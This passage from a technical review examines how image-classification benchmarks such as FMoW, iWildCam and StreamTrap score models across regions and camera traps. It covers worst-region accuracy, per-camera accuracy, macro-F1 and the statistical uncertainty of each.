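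Replacing the coordinates with a learned code for each region lowered worst-region accuracy to 51.7%. A simpler encoder, trained from scratch on sines and cosines of the latitude and longitude, reached 53.1%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the coordinates and from GeoCLIP's pretraining on them.

The 4-point margin over the leaderboard would probably shrink a little if the winning version were run again, because that version had the best of eight noisy scores. Crasto and Rolf tested eight versions of their design on FMoW, with two location encoders and four ways of combining location with image. All eight beat ERM in the worst region, which is good evidence that location helps. But only three beat the leaderboard's 51.8%, and the median of the eight is also about 51.8%.

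The region-guessing loss also lowered pooled accuracy. Without it, the same model scored 70.0% on pooled accuracy, 3.4 points higher, and 54.0% in the worst region, 1.8 points lower. Only the pooled difference is larger than the noise, so the version without the extra loss could be the better all-round model. But the 70.0% needs replication before anyone relies on it, because every other pooled FMoW score in the paper is between 64.5% and 67.1%.

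### Other ways of fine-tuning

Other work tries to fine-tune CLIP without destroying what it learned in pretraining. WiSE-FT, for example, averages the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned networks. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) compares several such methods on a smaller CLIP network, using worst-region accuracy as the OOD score for FMoW. WiSE-FT had strong ID accuracy but a more limited OOD gain, even with the best mixing weight, 0.9. The paper's own method had the highest worst-region accuracy, but a simple L2 penalty, which punishes squared distances, matched it.

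FMoW is a difficult case for this approach because CLIP does badly on it before fine-tuning, so there is less useful knowledge to preserve than on everyday photographs. A mixing weight of 0.9 presumably means that the best average gave 90% of the weight to the fine-tuned network.

Some fine-tuning papers don't address regional differences in accuracy. Yuan and colleagues, for example, judge their method on FMoW by overall ID and OOD accuracy, so their reported improvement could come entirely from Europe and the Americas.

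*Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) keeps the image features frozen and uses image style to reweight classifiers trained on the source domains. On FMoW, it reports better results than ERM, IRM and other baselines over five runs, and attributes them to the combination of frozen features and classifiers. Like Koh and colleagues, it treats years as domains.

That paper also reports average-region accuracy, the plain mean of the regional accuracies. The 2021 ERM baseline would score 51.6% on it, slightly below its pooled accuracy of 53.0%. Each region has a weight of 20%, so a 10-point change in Africa moves the average by 2 points, compared with 1.2 points for pooled accuracy. The average is a useful complement to the worst-region score because it also reflects changes in the other four regions.

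### Two traps in worst-region scores

Measured worst-region accuracy tends to be too low because it is the lowest of several noisy measurements. If a model's true accuracy were 60% in all five regions, each measured accuracy would be a little too high or too low by chance. With FMoW's OOD image counts, the expected worst-region score would be about 58.8%, assuming independent images. Oceania would most often be the lowest region because it has the fewest images.

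This bias is negligible while Africa is 20 points behind, because chance will almost never put another region last. It matters more as methods close the gap, and it lowers the worst-region accuracy of a model that is equally accurate in every region by about a point. The usual error bars don't correct for this. Miller and colleagues, for example, calculate a standard 95% interval for whichever region came out lowest, and they call the procedure heuristic.

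The second mistake is to quote a score from the wrong years. The 2021 ERM baseline has a worst-region accuracy of 48.9% on the OOD validation set (2013–2015) and 32.3% on the OOD test set (2016–2017). A reader who mistook the validation score for a test score would conclude that a 2021 DenseNet matches the fine-tuned CLIP network of 2025.

The regional gap is also smaller in the validation years, less than half the test-set gap in percentage points. If Africa, with 4.0% of the images, is the region with the lowest accuracy there, accuracy in the rest of the world is about 59.9%, which is 11 points higher. In probit units, the gap is 0.28, compared with 0.60 on the test set.

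Developers who use the validation set to choose a model for Africa therefore tune it on an easier version of the problem, with only 803 African images. The standard error of an accuracy near 49% on that many images is about 1.8 points, while the four 2021 methods differ by at most 2.4 points on the validation set.

### The same question on household photographs

Regional gaps also persist in ordinary photographs. *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2024) tested 98 models on two collections of photographs of household objects, taken and labelled by people around the world. DollarStreet has 38,000 images from 54 countries, and GeoDE has 61,000 images from six world regions. Both have roughly equal numbers of images per region, so Africa has far more influence on the pooled score than it does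 in FMoW.

Accuracy on the DollarStreet photos also rises linearly with accuracy on ImageNet (R² = 0.93), but the slope is shallow. For every 10 points that models gained on ImageNet, they gained about 5.3 on DollarStreet, compared with 11.8 on ImageNet-V2, a new test set built to imitate the original.

The models did best in Europe and worst in Africa, and progress on ImageNet did not close the gap. ResNets, an older type of network, had an average gap of 14.5 points on DollarStreet and 5.0 on GeoDE, while the best CLIP model had gaps of 17.0 and 6.5.

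Richards and colleagues also report that the DollarStreet gap more than tripled between the weakest models and the best. This may be less serious than it sounds, because they measure the gap in percentage points, and a very weak model is wrong nearly everywhere, so its gap can't be large. If Africa were a constant 0.6 probit units behind Europe, a model with 3% accuracy in Africa would have 10% in Europe, a gap of 7 points. For a model near 50%, the gap would be more than 23 points, so it would triple in points with no change in probit units. The comparison between ResNets and CLIP, where the gap grew by 1.5 to 2.5 points, is a better guide to recent progress.

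Richards and colleagues took existing models and mapped their ImageNet categories to the household objects, whereas the FMoW networks trained on satellite images for the task they were tested on, including 1,582 images from Africa. In both cases, better average performance didn't bring regional equality. Richards and colleagues found that larger models, more training data and common robustness techniques weren't enough to close the gap between progress on ImageNet and progress on the global photos. They saw more promise in training data that represents the world better, and retraining the FMoW baseline with later images is a small example of this approach.

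## Accuracy at individual cameras in iWildCam

Koh and colleagues reported FMoW accuracy for each of the five regions, but their iWildCam tables pool the 48 cameras in the OOD test set into one score. Someone with a single camera c would need accuracy_c, the share of that camera's test images that the model classifies correctly.

Later papers pool the cameras too. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (2021) reports overall accuracy and macro-F1, and Miller and colleagues fit their iWildCam trend to macro-F1 over all the cameras. None of these papers lists the 48 per-camera accuracies. *Chaos Is a LADDER* comes closest, with averages and minimums across the cameras. Anyone with a model's predictions can calculate the accuracy at each camera, and someone may have done so without publishing the results.

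### Why accuracy differs between cameras

A camera trap doesn't move, so its background, angle and range of light stay the same, and a network can learn to recognize the trees behind a species instead of the animal. That helps at the same camera but is useless or harmful at any other. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a detector for 31 classes of UK mammals and other subjects, notes that such models "learn the cameras as much as the animals" and that their accuracy routinely drops when people first use them somewhere new. The detector's test photos come from the same pool as its training photos, so its scores don't measure that drop.

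Accuracy at a camera also depends on which species live nearby. The most predictable error reported in the same paper is confusing roe deer with red deer, especially at a distance and in infrared light. A camera in a wood with both species is therefore a harder test than one in a wood with only badgers, even if the network has learned no false associations with either background.

Empty frames have an effect of their own. If a share e_c of a camera's photos is empty, then

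accuracy_c = e_c × r_empty + (1 − e_c) × r_animal

where r_empty and r_animal are the shares of empty and animal photos that the network classifies correctly. Suppose it gets 90% of empty frames and 55% of animal frames right. At a camera with 10% empty frames its accuracy is 58.5%. At one with 70%, the highest share of false triggers that Beery and colleagues give for a location, it is 79.5%. The network is equally good at recognizing animals in both places, and the scores are 21 points apart.

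### The 2018 measurement at seen and unseen cameras

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, van Horn and Perona, 2018) measured how much accuracy a classifier loses at cameras it was not trained on, three years before the WILDS tables. According to the paper, no earlier camera-trap study had reported results for unseen locations, not even one that reached 94.9% accuracy on a large Serengeti collection.

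"Recognition in Terra Incognita" uses 20 camera locations picked at random from a collection in the American Southwest. Because the locations are in one region, the species and landscape are similar, and the main difference between locations is the view. The 57,868 photos have 15 animal classes plus "empty". At ten locations, photos from even days were used for training and photos from odd days formed the "seen" test. Nine other locations formed the "unseen" test, and one more was used for validation. There were 13,553 training images, 15,827 seen test images and 23,275 unseen test images.

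The network was an Inception-v3 pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the share of answers it got wrong.

| Input | Error at seen locations (%) | Error at unseen locations (%) | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photos, including empty ones | 20.83 | 41.08 | 97% |
| Whole photos, animals only | 19.06 | 41.04 | 115% |
| Photos cropped to the animal | 8.14 | 19.56 | 140% |
| Cropped, using the most confident frame in each sequence | 7.06 | 15.77 | 123% |

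On whole photos of animals, accuracy fell from 80.9% at seen locations to 59.0% at unseen ones. Cropping removed most of the background and halved the errors, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at unseen locations. Background is therefore probably not the only cause. Light, distance and angle also change with the camera, and cropping doesn't remove those differences.

Beery and colleagues found similar overall mixes of species in the seen and unseen groups, so a different mix is unlikely to explain the average loss in accuracy. The mix could still affect accuracy at individual locations, since each had its own distribution of species.

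They also estimated how much extra data would make up the difference. To reach an error of 18% on whole photos, a class needed about 500 training examples when tested at seen locations and about 10,000 at unseen ones. These figures are rough because they come from straight lines fitted through the classes' errors, and those lines explain only about a quarter of the variation on average. Error here is one minus the area under a precision-recall curve, not the share of wrong answers.

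Detecting animals transferred to unseen locations better than identifying their species did. Detectors that draw a box around any animal scored about 77% on mean average precision, a standard detection metric, at seen locations and 70% to 71% at unseen ones. When each sequence was scored by its most confident frame, the scores at seen and unseen locations were within one percentage point of each other.

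The 2018 paper pools the results from its nine unseen locations, as WILDS does for its 48 cameras. A loss of 22 points could mean that all nine lost about that much, or that three lost far more and the others lost little.

### Images per camera and their weights

Koh and colleagues report that the number of images per camera ranges from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194. The mean is 629, more than three times the median, because a few cameras supply thousands of images. If the random split had put the largest camera in the OOD test set, its images would have made up a fifth of that set.

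Pooled accuracy gives every image the same weight. The alternative is to give every camera the same weight:

camera-averaged accuracy = (1 / C) × Σ accuracy_c

where C is the number of cameras. An invented example with four cameras shows how far apart the two can be.

| Camera | Images | Accuracy of model 1 | Accuracy of model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,494 | 85% | 87% |
| B | 1,000 | 60% | 50% |
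| C | 194 | 50% | 40% |
| D | 20 | 25% | 15% |
| All images weighted equally | 9,708 | 81.6% | 82.1% |
| All cameras weighted equally | | 55.0% | 48.0% |

Model 1 scores 82% or 55%, depending on how the cameras are weighted. Model 2 is 2 points more accurate than Model 1 at the largest camera and 10 points less accurate at each of the others, so its pooled accuracy is higher but its average accuracy across cameras is 7 points lower.

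An agency that wants to know how many of its labels are right should weight images equally. Someone about to put up a new camera should use the camera average, because it estimates the accuracy at a camera drawn at random. However, cameras with few photos make this average noisy. If one of 48 cameras has a single photo, whether the model gets that photo right changes the camera average by 2.1 points, but it changes pooled accuracy over 42,791 images by only 0.002 points.

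### Camera averages for iWildCam's own test cameras

*Chaos Is a LADDER* averages only over test cameras with at least 50 images, which leaves 35 of the 48 cameras and 42,477 of the 42,791 images. The 13 excluded cameras have 314 images in total, about 24 each, and make up 0.7% of the pooled score.

The paper compares ERM with several other methods over five runs. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation in brackets. The last column is calculated.

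| Method | Pooled accuracy | Average over 35 cameras | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 42.3 (5.5) | 33.3 (7.6) | 9.0 |
| IRM | 34.6 (10.1) | 23.4 (9.7) | 11.2 |
| DSNR | 47.4 (8.0) | 39.4 (2.1) | 7.9 |
| ARM-CML | 54.1 (1.0) | 49.5 (0.8) | 4.6 |
| LADDER, group gate | 59.2 (3.1) | 48.3 (2.0) | 10.9 |
| LADDER | 61.7 (1.8) | 50.0 (0.8) | 11.7 |

The camera average is lower than the pooled score for every method in the paper, including those not in the table. Cameras with many photos are therefore easier on the whole, perhaps because more of their photos are empty or show common animals. Someone using one of these networks on an ordinary camera should expect accuracy 5 to 12 points below the pooled score.

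The weights also change how the methods compare. The paper's own method, LADDER, leads ARM-CML by 7.6 points on pooled accuracy but by only 0.5 points on the camera average. For a new camera, LADDER combines the classifiers of the six training cameras whose photos are most similar in style. ARM-CML gives the network each photo with an average summary of unlabelled photos from the new camera.

These two leads imply that ARM-CML is more accurate at one or more of the 35 cameras. If LADDER were at least as accurate at all 35, its leads would add up to 35 × 0.49, or about 17 points. Even if all 17 points came from a single camera with 8,494 images, the most that any iWildCam camera has, that camera would be a fifth of the test set and would raise the pooled score by only about 3.4 points. The 13 small cameras could add at most 0.7, for a total of about 4.1 points, but the actual lead is 7.6.

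Accuracy at the worst camera is less informative, because across all 48 cameras it was 0% for every method in every run. Among the 35 larger cameras, the average minimum was still between 0% and 2%. On average, ERM misclassified every photo at 1.4 of these cameras, and IRM did so at 4.0. Zero accuracy at a camera with 50 or more photos suggests a systematic mistake. For example, nearly all the photos might show one species that the network mistakes for another.

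These numbers come from weak networks. ERM reached 42.3% pooled accuracy, against 71.6% for the 2021 WILDS baseline. The newer networks were trained on only the 64 largest of the 243 training cameras, with smaller images and a loss function that gives rare species extra weight. A stronger network might have a smaller difference between the two averages and fewer cameras with zero accuracy. The averages also depend on the minimum number of images required per camera. LADDER's camera average is 51.5% with a minimum of 25 images, 50.0% with 50, 47.8% with 100 and 51.6% with 200.

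### The uncertainty of one camera's score

Suppose that a model classifies 70% of the photos correctly at a camera with 194 test images, the median. If the images were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 194) = 3.3 points

and the 95% interval would be 6.4 points either side, from about 64% to 76%. Two models that differ by 5 points at this camera could easily be equally good.

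Bursts make the interval wider. Five frames of the same sleeping antelope, a second apart, are closer to one test question than to five. If bursts have m frames, and ρ is the correlation between the model's being right on one frame and on another in the same burst, the variance grows by the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For the median camera, the 95% interval becomes:

| Frames per burst | Half-width if ρ = 0.5 | Half-width if ρ = 1 |
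|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 points | 6.4 points |
| 3 | 9.1 points | 11.2 points |
| 5 | 11.2 points | 14.4 points |
| 10 | 15.1 points | 20.4 points |

The 2018 experiments give a rough idea of ρ. At unseen locations, the network misclassified 41.0% of single photos and got every frame wrong in 28.7% of sequences. If a sequence had three frames and the errors were independent, all three would be wrong only 7% of the time (0.41³). Some sequences had just one frame, which raises the 28.7%, but errors within a sequence are clearly correlated.

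Photos from the same camera can be related even when they don't belong to the same burst. The same fox may pass the same fence every night, and a network that fails on it once will probably fail again next week. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) tests species classifiers for African camera traps on data from outside their training sets. To account for related photos, it draws whole camera sites at random with replacement 1,000 times, recalculates the score each time and takes the confidence interval from the spread of the results. For one dataset that doesn't record the site, it draws whole image sequences instead.

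That method gives a valid interval for an average over many cameras, but not for a single camera, because that is only one site. The best available substitute is to resample that camera's days or bursts, but the resulting interval doesn't account for how accuracy might change next season.

### Two sets of unseen cameras

The WILDS tables contain one indirect measure of how much cameras differ. The same ERM networks reached 62.7% pooled accuracy on the OOD validation set and 71.6% on the OOD test set. Both sets are random draws of unseen cameras, and accuracy was lower on the validation set even though Koh and colleagues chose the settings on it.

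If all images were independent, the standard error of the 8.9-point difference would be about 0.45 points, and the difference would be some 20 standard errors from zero. The validation set has only 32 cameras, though, and the test set 48, so the luck of the draw matters far more than the number of photos. If a camera's accuracy typically differs from the average by s points, the pooled score of a random set of cameras has a standard error of about

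s × √(Σ w_c²)

where w_c is camera c's share of the images. Suppose that one test camera has a fifth of the images and the other 47 share the rest equally. The 48 cameras are then worth only 19 equal ones. With s at 20 points, an assumed value, the standard error of the test score is 4.6 points. The validation score's would be at least 3.5. An 8.9-point difference is about 1.5 standard errors of the difference between them, which is unremarkable.

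On the same assumption, the 95% interval for the 71.6% would extend about 9 points on either side. The standard deviation between training runs, 2.5 points, looks small next to that.

The difference could come partly from the number of images per camera, which averages 891 in the test set and 468 in the validation set, since cameras with more images seem to be easier. A larger share of empty frames in the test set could also contribute. If accuracy is 90% on empty frames and 55% on animals, as assumed earlier, that share would have to be 25 points higher than in the validation set to explain the whole 8.9-point difference.

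### StreamTrap

The best evidence on accuracy at individual cameras comes from StreamTrap, a different benchmark from iWildCam. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, built it from 546 camera traps in 17 public datasets. Each camera has more than 1,000 usable photos spread over at least six months. They divided each camera's record into periods of about 30 days, merging periods with fewer than 200 images into their neighbours.

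They first tested BioCLIP 2, a large model pretrained on images of living things and their names, without further training. For each photo, the model chooses the best match from a list of species known to occur at that camera. The score is the accuracy averaged over species within each period, then over periods.

BioCLIP 2 averaged 84.3% over the 546 cameras. Its accuracy was above 90% at 161 cameras, between 80% and 90% at 223, and between 50% and 80% at 162. If the accuracies followed a bell curve, these counts would imply a standard deviation of 8 to 11 points between cameras. Some of that variation is measurement noise, because a species with few photos counts as much as a common one.

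The model's average confidence at a camera correlated moderately with its accuracy there, but many cameras didn't fit the pattern. Jeon and colleagues conclude that a user can't judge from confidence alone whether the model will be good enough at a new site.

#### Training on a camera's own photos

The obvious way to improve accuracy at a weak camera is to label some of its photos and train on them. Jeon and colleagues tested this in the order it would happen in the field. At the end of each period, they trained the model on all the labelled photos so far, then tested it on the next period. They did this for 20 cameras chosen to cover the whole range of starting accuracies. The table shows five of them, with all scores in percent.

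| Camera | No training | Ordinary training on past photos | Improved training on past photos | Improved training on all periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 97.7 | 73.6 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| C6 | 84.3 | 33.3 | 79.2 | 91.5 |
| C12 | 73.8 | 50.0 | 70.1 | 88.5 |
| C16 | 66.0 | 11.4 | 76.6 | 83.9 |
| C20 | 55.8 | 45.7 | 82.6 | 93.4 |
| Average of all 20 | 75.8 | 53.2 | 82.2 | 90.4 |

Ordinary training lowered average accuracy from 75.8% to 53.2% and made the model worse at all 20 cameras. The loss averaged 22.6 points but ranged from 0.4 points at one camera to 54.6 at another.

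Part of the reason is that a camera photographs only the animals that pass it, so some species appear much more often than others. At a typical camera, the two most common species make up about 71% of the photos, while the two rarest have about 49 photos in total. A network trained on these photos learns to favour the common species, but the score gives rare species equal weight.

The mix of species at a camera also changes with the seasons. Jeon and colleagues measure this by adding up the absolute changes in each species' share of the photos from one period to the next. The sum is 0 if the mix stays the same and 2 if the two periods have no species in common. A move from 70% deer and 30% foxes to the reverse would score 0.8. They show one camera with an average of 0.12 and another with 0.77. At the second camera, accuracy in one month is weak evidence of accuracy in the next.

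To separate these causes, the researchers also trained a model on labelled photos from every period and tested it on held-out photos from the same periods. This removes most of the shift over time, but training still made the model worse at 214 of the 546 cameras. The web page for *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* links these failures to training only on past photos, and it gives different averages for the 20 cameras (81.9% before ordinary training and 67.9% after). The paper's own tables and text support the figures above.

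The improved method changes the loss function so that common species don't dominate, and it freezes the original network and trains a small number of added weights. When trained on photos from every period, it beat the untrained model at 474 of the 546 cameras. When trained only on past photos, it raised average accuracy across the 20 cameras to 82.2%. In that test, Jeon and colleagues' table shows it behind the untrained model at five of the 20 cameras, including C6 and C12 above, although they write that it consistently outperforms that model. Accuracy at all five had started at 73% or higher.

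Photo quality and chance explain some of the remaining failures. Among the 72 cameras where even training on every period didn't help, most lost 5 points or less. Sixteen cameras lost between 5 and 10 points, mainly because of blurred or badly exposed photos. Six lost more than 10, and their training and test photos differed sharply. For example, one set was mostly taken in the daytime and the other mostly at night.

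#### How the StreamTrap test differs from iWildCam's

| | iWildCam OOD test | StreamTrap |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 48, none of them in the training set | 546, with training on the same camera's earlier photos in some tests |
| Pictures | whole photos, many of them empty | crops around a detected animal, never empty |
| Possible answers | 182 labels | the species known at that camera |
| Small cameras | included | excluded below about 1,000 photos |
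| Main scores | pooled accuracy and macro-F1 | accuracy averaged over species, then over periods |

StreamTrap is easier in most of these respects, and its short list of species matters most. When Jeon and colleagues replaced that list with all 1,096 classes in the benchmark for ten randomly chosen cameras, the accuracy of BioCLIP 2 without further training fell from 82.5% to 37.8%. The 161 cameras above 90% are therefore ones where someone already knows which animals to expect. Adding the rare species that the main test leaves out lowered the average for the same ten cameras to 73.1%.

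iWildCam's 48 cameras probably differ from each other by more than StreamTrap's. They include empty frames, tiny samples and a label list that doesn't depend on the site, and each of these adds to the spread. That is an inference from the designs, since nobody has run the same model through both tests.

### Variation between cameras and the linear trend

A camera with low scores can still have its own linear trend, so it departs from the trend only if models with better ID scores do no better there. Almost all the evidence about single cameras concerns the level of accuracy, which varies widely: by 22 points between groups of seen and unseen locations in 2018, by 8.9 points between two random sets of unseen cameras in WILDS, and from the fifties to the high nineties across StreamTrap.

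There is less evidence about the ranking of models. The two leads in *Chaos Is a LADDER* imply that the better method overall loses to a weaker one at one or more iWildCam cameras, and improved training in StreamTrap helps at 15 of 20 cameras and hurts at five. Neither result tests the trend, because the methods in both studies adjust to the camera in use, unlike the fixed models that Miller and colleagues plotted, and neither study compares the scores at each camera with ID scores. The closest result to a direct test is still from the single Terra Incognita location in Salaudeen and colleagues' study, where the trend held.

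Cameras are known to vary, but nobody has shown that any one of iWildCam's cameras departs from the linear trend. Only a separate plot for each camera could show whether any do, and at most 35 of the 48 cameras have enough photos for a useful plot. At a camera with the median number of photos, bursts alone could scatter the plotted accuracies by 10 percentage points or more.

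## Macro-F1, rare species and the ranking of models on iWildCam

In pooled accuracy, a few busy cameras outweigh all the others, and common species outweigh rare ones. Koh and colleagues therefore rank iWildCam models by macro-F1, which gives every species equal weight. Using macro-F1 changes the order of the 2021 baselines and makes the drop in performance at new cameras under ordinary training look about four times as large. It also makes the ranking depend on species with very few test photos, some of which may come from a single camera.

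### From precision and recall to macro-F1

Take one species, k. Let TP_k be the number of its photos that the model labels correctly, FN_k the number that it misses, and FP_k the number of other photos that it wrongly labels as k. Then

precision_k = TP_k / (TP_k + FP_k)

recall_k = TP_k / (TP_k + FN_k)

F1_k = 2 × precision_k × recall_k / (precision_k + recall_k)

For ocelots, precision is the share of the model's "ocelot" labels that are right, and recall is the share of ocelot photos that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two. A model with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 18%, not 55%. Macro-F1 is the plain average over classes:

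macro-F1 = (1 / K) × Σ F1_k

In WILDS, macro-F1 is averaged over only the K classes that occur in the split, so K differs between splits and can be well below 182. "Empty" counts as one class, the same as any species.

Suppose a test set has 900 empty frames, 90 deer and 10 ocelots. Model A labels every ocelot as empty and gets everything else right. Model B identifies every ocelot but labels 50 of the empty frames as deer.

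| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| F1, empty | 99.4% | 97.1% |
| F1, deer | 100% | 78.3% |
| F1, ocelot | 0% | 100% |
| Macro-F1 | 66.5% | 91.8% |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 95.0% |

Model B labels all 90 deer images correctly and mislabels 50 other images as deer, which gives it a precision of 64.3%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 78.3% on deer.

Model A leads by 4 points on accuracy but trails by 25 on macro-F1. The ten ocelot photos account for 1 point of accuracy and 33 points of macro-F1. Model B is better for finding ocelots, but Model A is better for counting deer, because Model B labels 140 photos as deer when only 90 show deer.

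The choice of which classes to average can affect macro-F1 as much as the choice of model. Without its ocelot photos, the test set would have 990 images, and Model A would score 100% on both metrics with no change to the model. Suppose another model labels 20 of the empty frames in that smaller test set as ocelots and gets everything else right. WILDS leaves the ocelot's F1 of zero out of the average because the class isn't in the split, so the model's macro-F1 is 99.4%. Averaging over every class the model predicted would give 66.3%.

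### The 2021 baselines under both metrics

Koh and colleagues ran the four baseline methods on iWildCam and also tried ordinary training with weights that make every label count equally. The table gives test scores in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs in brackets.

| Method | Accuracy, ID | Accuracy, OOD | Macro-F1, ID | Macro-F1, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.7 (0.3) | 71.6 (2.5) | 47.0 (1.4) | 31.0 (1.3) |
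| CORAL | 73.7 (0.4) | 73.3 (4.3) | 43.5 (3.5) | 32.8 (0.1) |
| Group DRO | 71.6 (2.7) | 72.7 (2.0) | 37.5 (1.7) | 23.9 (2.1) |
| Equal label weights | 70.8 (1.5) | 68.8 (1.6) | 42.2 (1.4) | 26.2 (1.4) |
| IRM | 59.9 (8.1) | 59.8 (3.7) | 22.4 (7.7) | 15.1 (4.9) |

ERM loses 4.1 points of accuracy and 16.0 points of macro-F1 at new cameras. The other methods' accuracy changes by between −2.0 and +1.1 points, with Group DRO slightly more accurate at new cameras than at familiar ones, but their macro-F1 falls by 7 to 16 points. A reader who looked only at accuracy would conclude that new cameras are barely a problem.

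Accuracy can hold up at new cameras because a few labels cover most of the photos. A network that still recognizes empty frames, turkeys and impala at a new camera keeps most of its accuracy, even if it fails on dozens of rarer animals. The mix of labels also differs between the test sets, and a larger share of easy photos at the new cameras could offset losses in recognition.

Group DRO beats ERM by 1.1 points on OOD accuracy, but this is about 0.6 standard errors of the difference and could easily be chance. On macro-F1 it trails ERM by 7.1 points, a clear difference of about 5 standard errors. The two metrics therefore don't quite contradict each other.

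Group DRO may do poorly because it gives the most weight to the training cameras with the highest loss. Each camera records only a few species, so the method may give too little weight to other species. Koh and colleagues suspect that IRM does poorly because the usual estimate of its penalty can be biased when domains are small.

Weighting the labels equally lowered macro-F1 from 31.0% to 26.2%, although it seems a natural way to raise it. Perhaps the network memorized the few training photos of each rare species along with their backgrounds, which don't recur at new cameras. It may also have predicted rare species too often, which would lower their precision. Koh and colleagues don't report precision and recall separately, so we can't tell from their table whether either explanation is right.

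CORAL has the highest OOD accuracy and macro-F1, although Koh and colleagues write that none of the three robustness methods improved on ERM. Their reading is defensible. CORAL leads by 1.7 points of accuracy, which is well within the noise, and by 1.8 points of macro-F1, which is about 2.4 standard errors, but each score comes from only three runs. On the OOD validation cameras, ERM leads by 2.4 points of accuracy and 0.4 of macro-F1, so a developer who followed the rules and chose by validation score would have picked ERM.

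### Scores from splits with different species

All five methods have higher accuracy but lower macro-F1 on the OOD test set than on the OOD validation set, both of which contain unseen cameras. Accuracy is 9 to 13 points higher, and macro-F1 is 2 to 6 points lower. For ERM, accuracy is 8.9 points higher and macro-F1 is 6.4 points lower, at 31.0% against 37.4%.

Koh and colleagues attribute this to differences between the splits. The validation cameras have a smaller proportion of empty frames, which lowers accuracy. A rare species may also appear in only one of the splits, and macro-F1 averages over the species present in each.

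The list of species in a split can change macro-F1 considerably. Suppose a model averages an F1 of 40% over 50 classes. If a second split adds 10 rare classes on which the model scores zero, macro-F1 drops to 33.3%, even though the scores on the original 50 are unchanged. That 6.7-point drop is about the size of ERM's difference between validation and test.

The same problem affects the 16-point gap between the ID and OOD test sets, because those splits don't have identical species either. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* provides a rough check. It reports that a CLIP network with no training on iWildCam, working only from the class names, scores a macro-F1 of 8.7% on the ID test set and 11.0% on the OOD test set. This network was not trained on either group of cameras, so it should do worse on the OOD set if those species and photos were harder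 in themselves, but it does slightly better.

This is weak evidence that the trained models' scores drop because the cameras change, not because the test is harder. It is weak because a network that scores 10% recognizes few of the species, and its score may depend on which animals have helpful names. It doesn't replace the mixed-to-test comparison, which iWildCam lacks.

### Species with ten photos or fewer

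Many iWildCam classes have 10 or fewer test photos, as Miller and colleagues point out, which is too few to estimate a model's performance on those classes well. They built an approximate confidence interval in two steps to put error bars on their plots.

Each species first gets an interval around its F1. For a species with n test photos, the interval's half-width δ is that of a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for a success rate when half of n trials succeed. This choice is cautious because an even split gives about the widest interval that n trials can produce.

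| Test photos of the species | Half-width δ |
|---|---|
| 2 | 49 points |
| 10 | 31 points |
| 100 | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points |

They then average the δ values over the C classes in the test set and divide by √C to get the margin of error for macro-F1. With 100 classes, half with 10 photos and half with 100, the average δ is 20.7 points and the margin is 2.1 points either side. CORAL's 1.8-point lead over ERM would be within that margin.

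Miller and colleagues call this a heuristic and think that it may be too pessimistic for single species. In some respects it is too optimistic:

- They say that δ is sure to cover the uncertainty in precision as well as recall. That holds only if the model names the species at least n times. If it says "ocelot" twice in a test set with 10 ocelot photos, its precision rests on two photos.
- Independent errors combine through the average of δ², not of δ. In the example, that widens the interval from 2.1 to 2.3 points.
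- The formula treats photos as independent, which photos from the same burst are not.

The iWildCam trend is hard to refute because the error bars are wide enough to reach many lines besides the fitted one. When Miller and colleagues trained networks without weight decay, the error bars of every model except an AlexNet trained from scratch reached the fitted line.

They decided against the bootstrap, the usual tool for a score with no simple error formula. A bootstrap recalculates the score on many samples the size of the test set, drawn from it with replacement. A species with k photos is missing from about e^(−k) of these samples, which is 37% for one photo, 14% for two, and almost none for ten. When a species is missing, WILDS averages over the remaining ones, which biases the score. The bias is upward if the model does badly on the missing species, as it tends to do on rare ones.

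### A species seen at one camera

Macro-F1 weights species, not cameras. The correct labels for species k are a sum over cameras,

TP_k = Σ_c TP_k,c

and the same holds for the missed photos. If only camera c recorded the species, recall_k is simply the model's recall for that species at camera c. False labels can still come from other cameras and lower the precision, but apart from that, the score for the species is a score for one camera.

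*Improving Baselines in the Wild* counted the different labels at each of iWildCam's 323 cameras. Half of the cameras have fewer than five, the 75th percentile is ten, and no camera has more than 24 of the 182 labels. The 48 test cameras are also spread over several countries, so the F1 scores of many rare species probably depend on one or two cameras.

A camera's influence on macro-F1 therefore has little to do with its size. In a test set with 100 classes, one camera might supply 20 photos, ten each of two species that occur nowhere else. If the model goes from classifying all 20 correctly to getting them all wrong, macro-F1 falls by about 2 points, while pooled accuracy over 42,791 images falls by 0.05 points. Errors at a camera with 4,000 photos of empty forest and common deer could lower macro-F1 by 2 points only if the model's scores on those shared classes collapsed across the whole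 test set, or if it mislabeled many of the camera's photos as other species.

Macro-F1 differs from both a pooled score and a camera average because it gives most weight to cameras with unusual animals. The score alone doesn't show which cameras those are, and two models with the same macro-F1 may fail at different places.

The link between cameras and species also makes uncertainty harder to measure. Resampling whole cameras is the right way to allow for related photos, but it leaves each of the 48 test cameras out of 36% of the samples. Any species recorded only at a missing camera is then missing too, however many photos it has. The bias that Miller and colleagues wanted to avoid would then affect species with hundreds of photos as well as those with one or two.

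*Improving Baselines in the Wild* raises the related concern that methods using camera labels could go wrong when the camera nearly determines the species. None of the domain-based methods consistently beat ordinary training in WILDS, but the paper does not claim that this problem is the reason.

### The choice of metric during training

Researchers use a metric to choose a model as well as to score it. During training they save copies of the network, called checkpoints, and keep the one with the best validation score. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* reran ordinary training on iWildCam and picked the best checkpoint from the same runs twice, once by OOD validation accuracy and once by OOD validation macro-F1.

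| Checkpoint | Accuracy, OOD validation | Macro-F1, OOD validation | Accuracy, OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|
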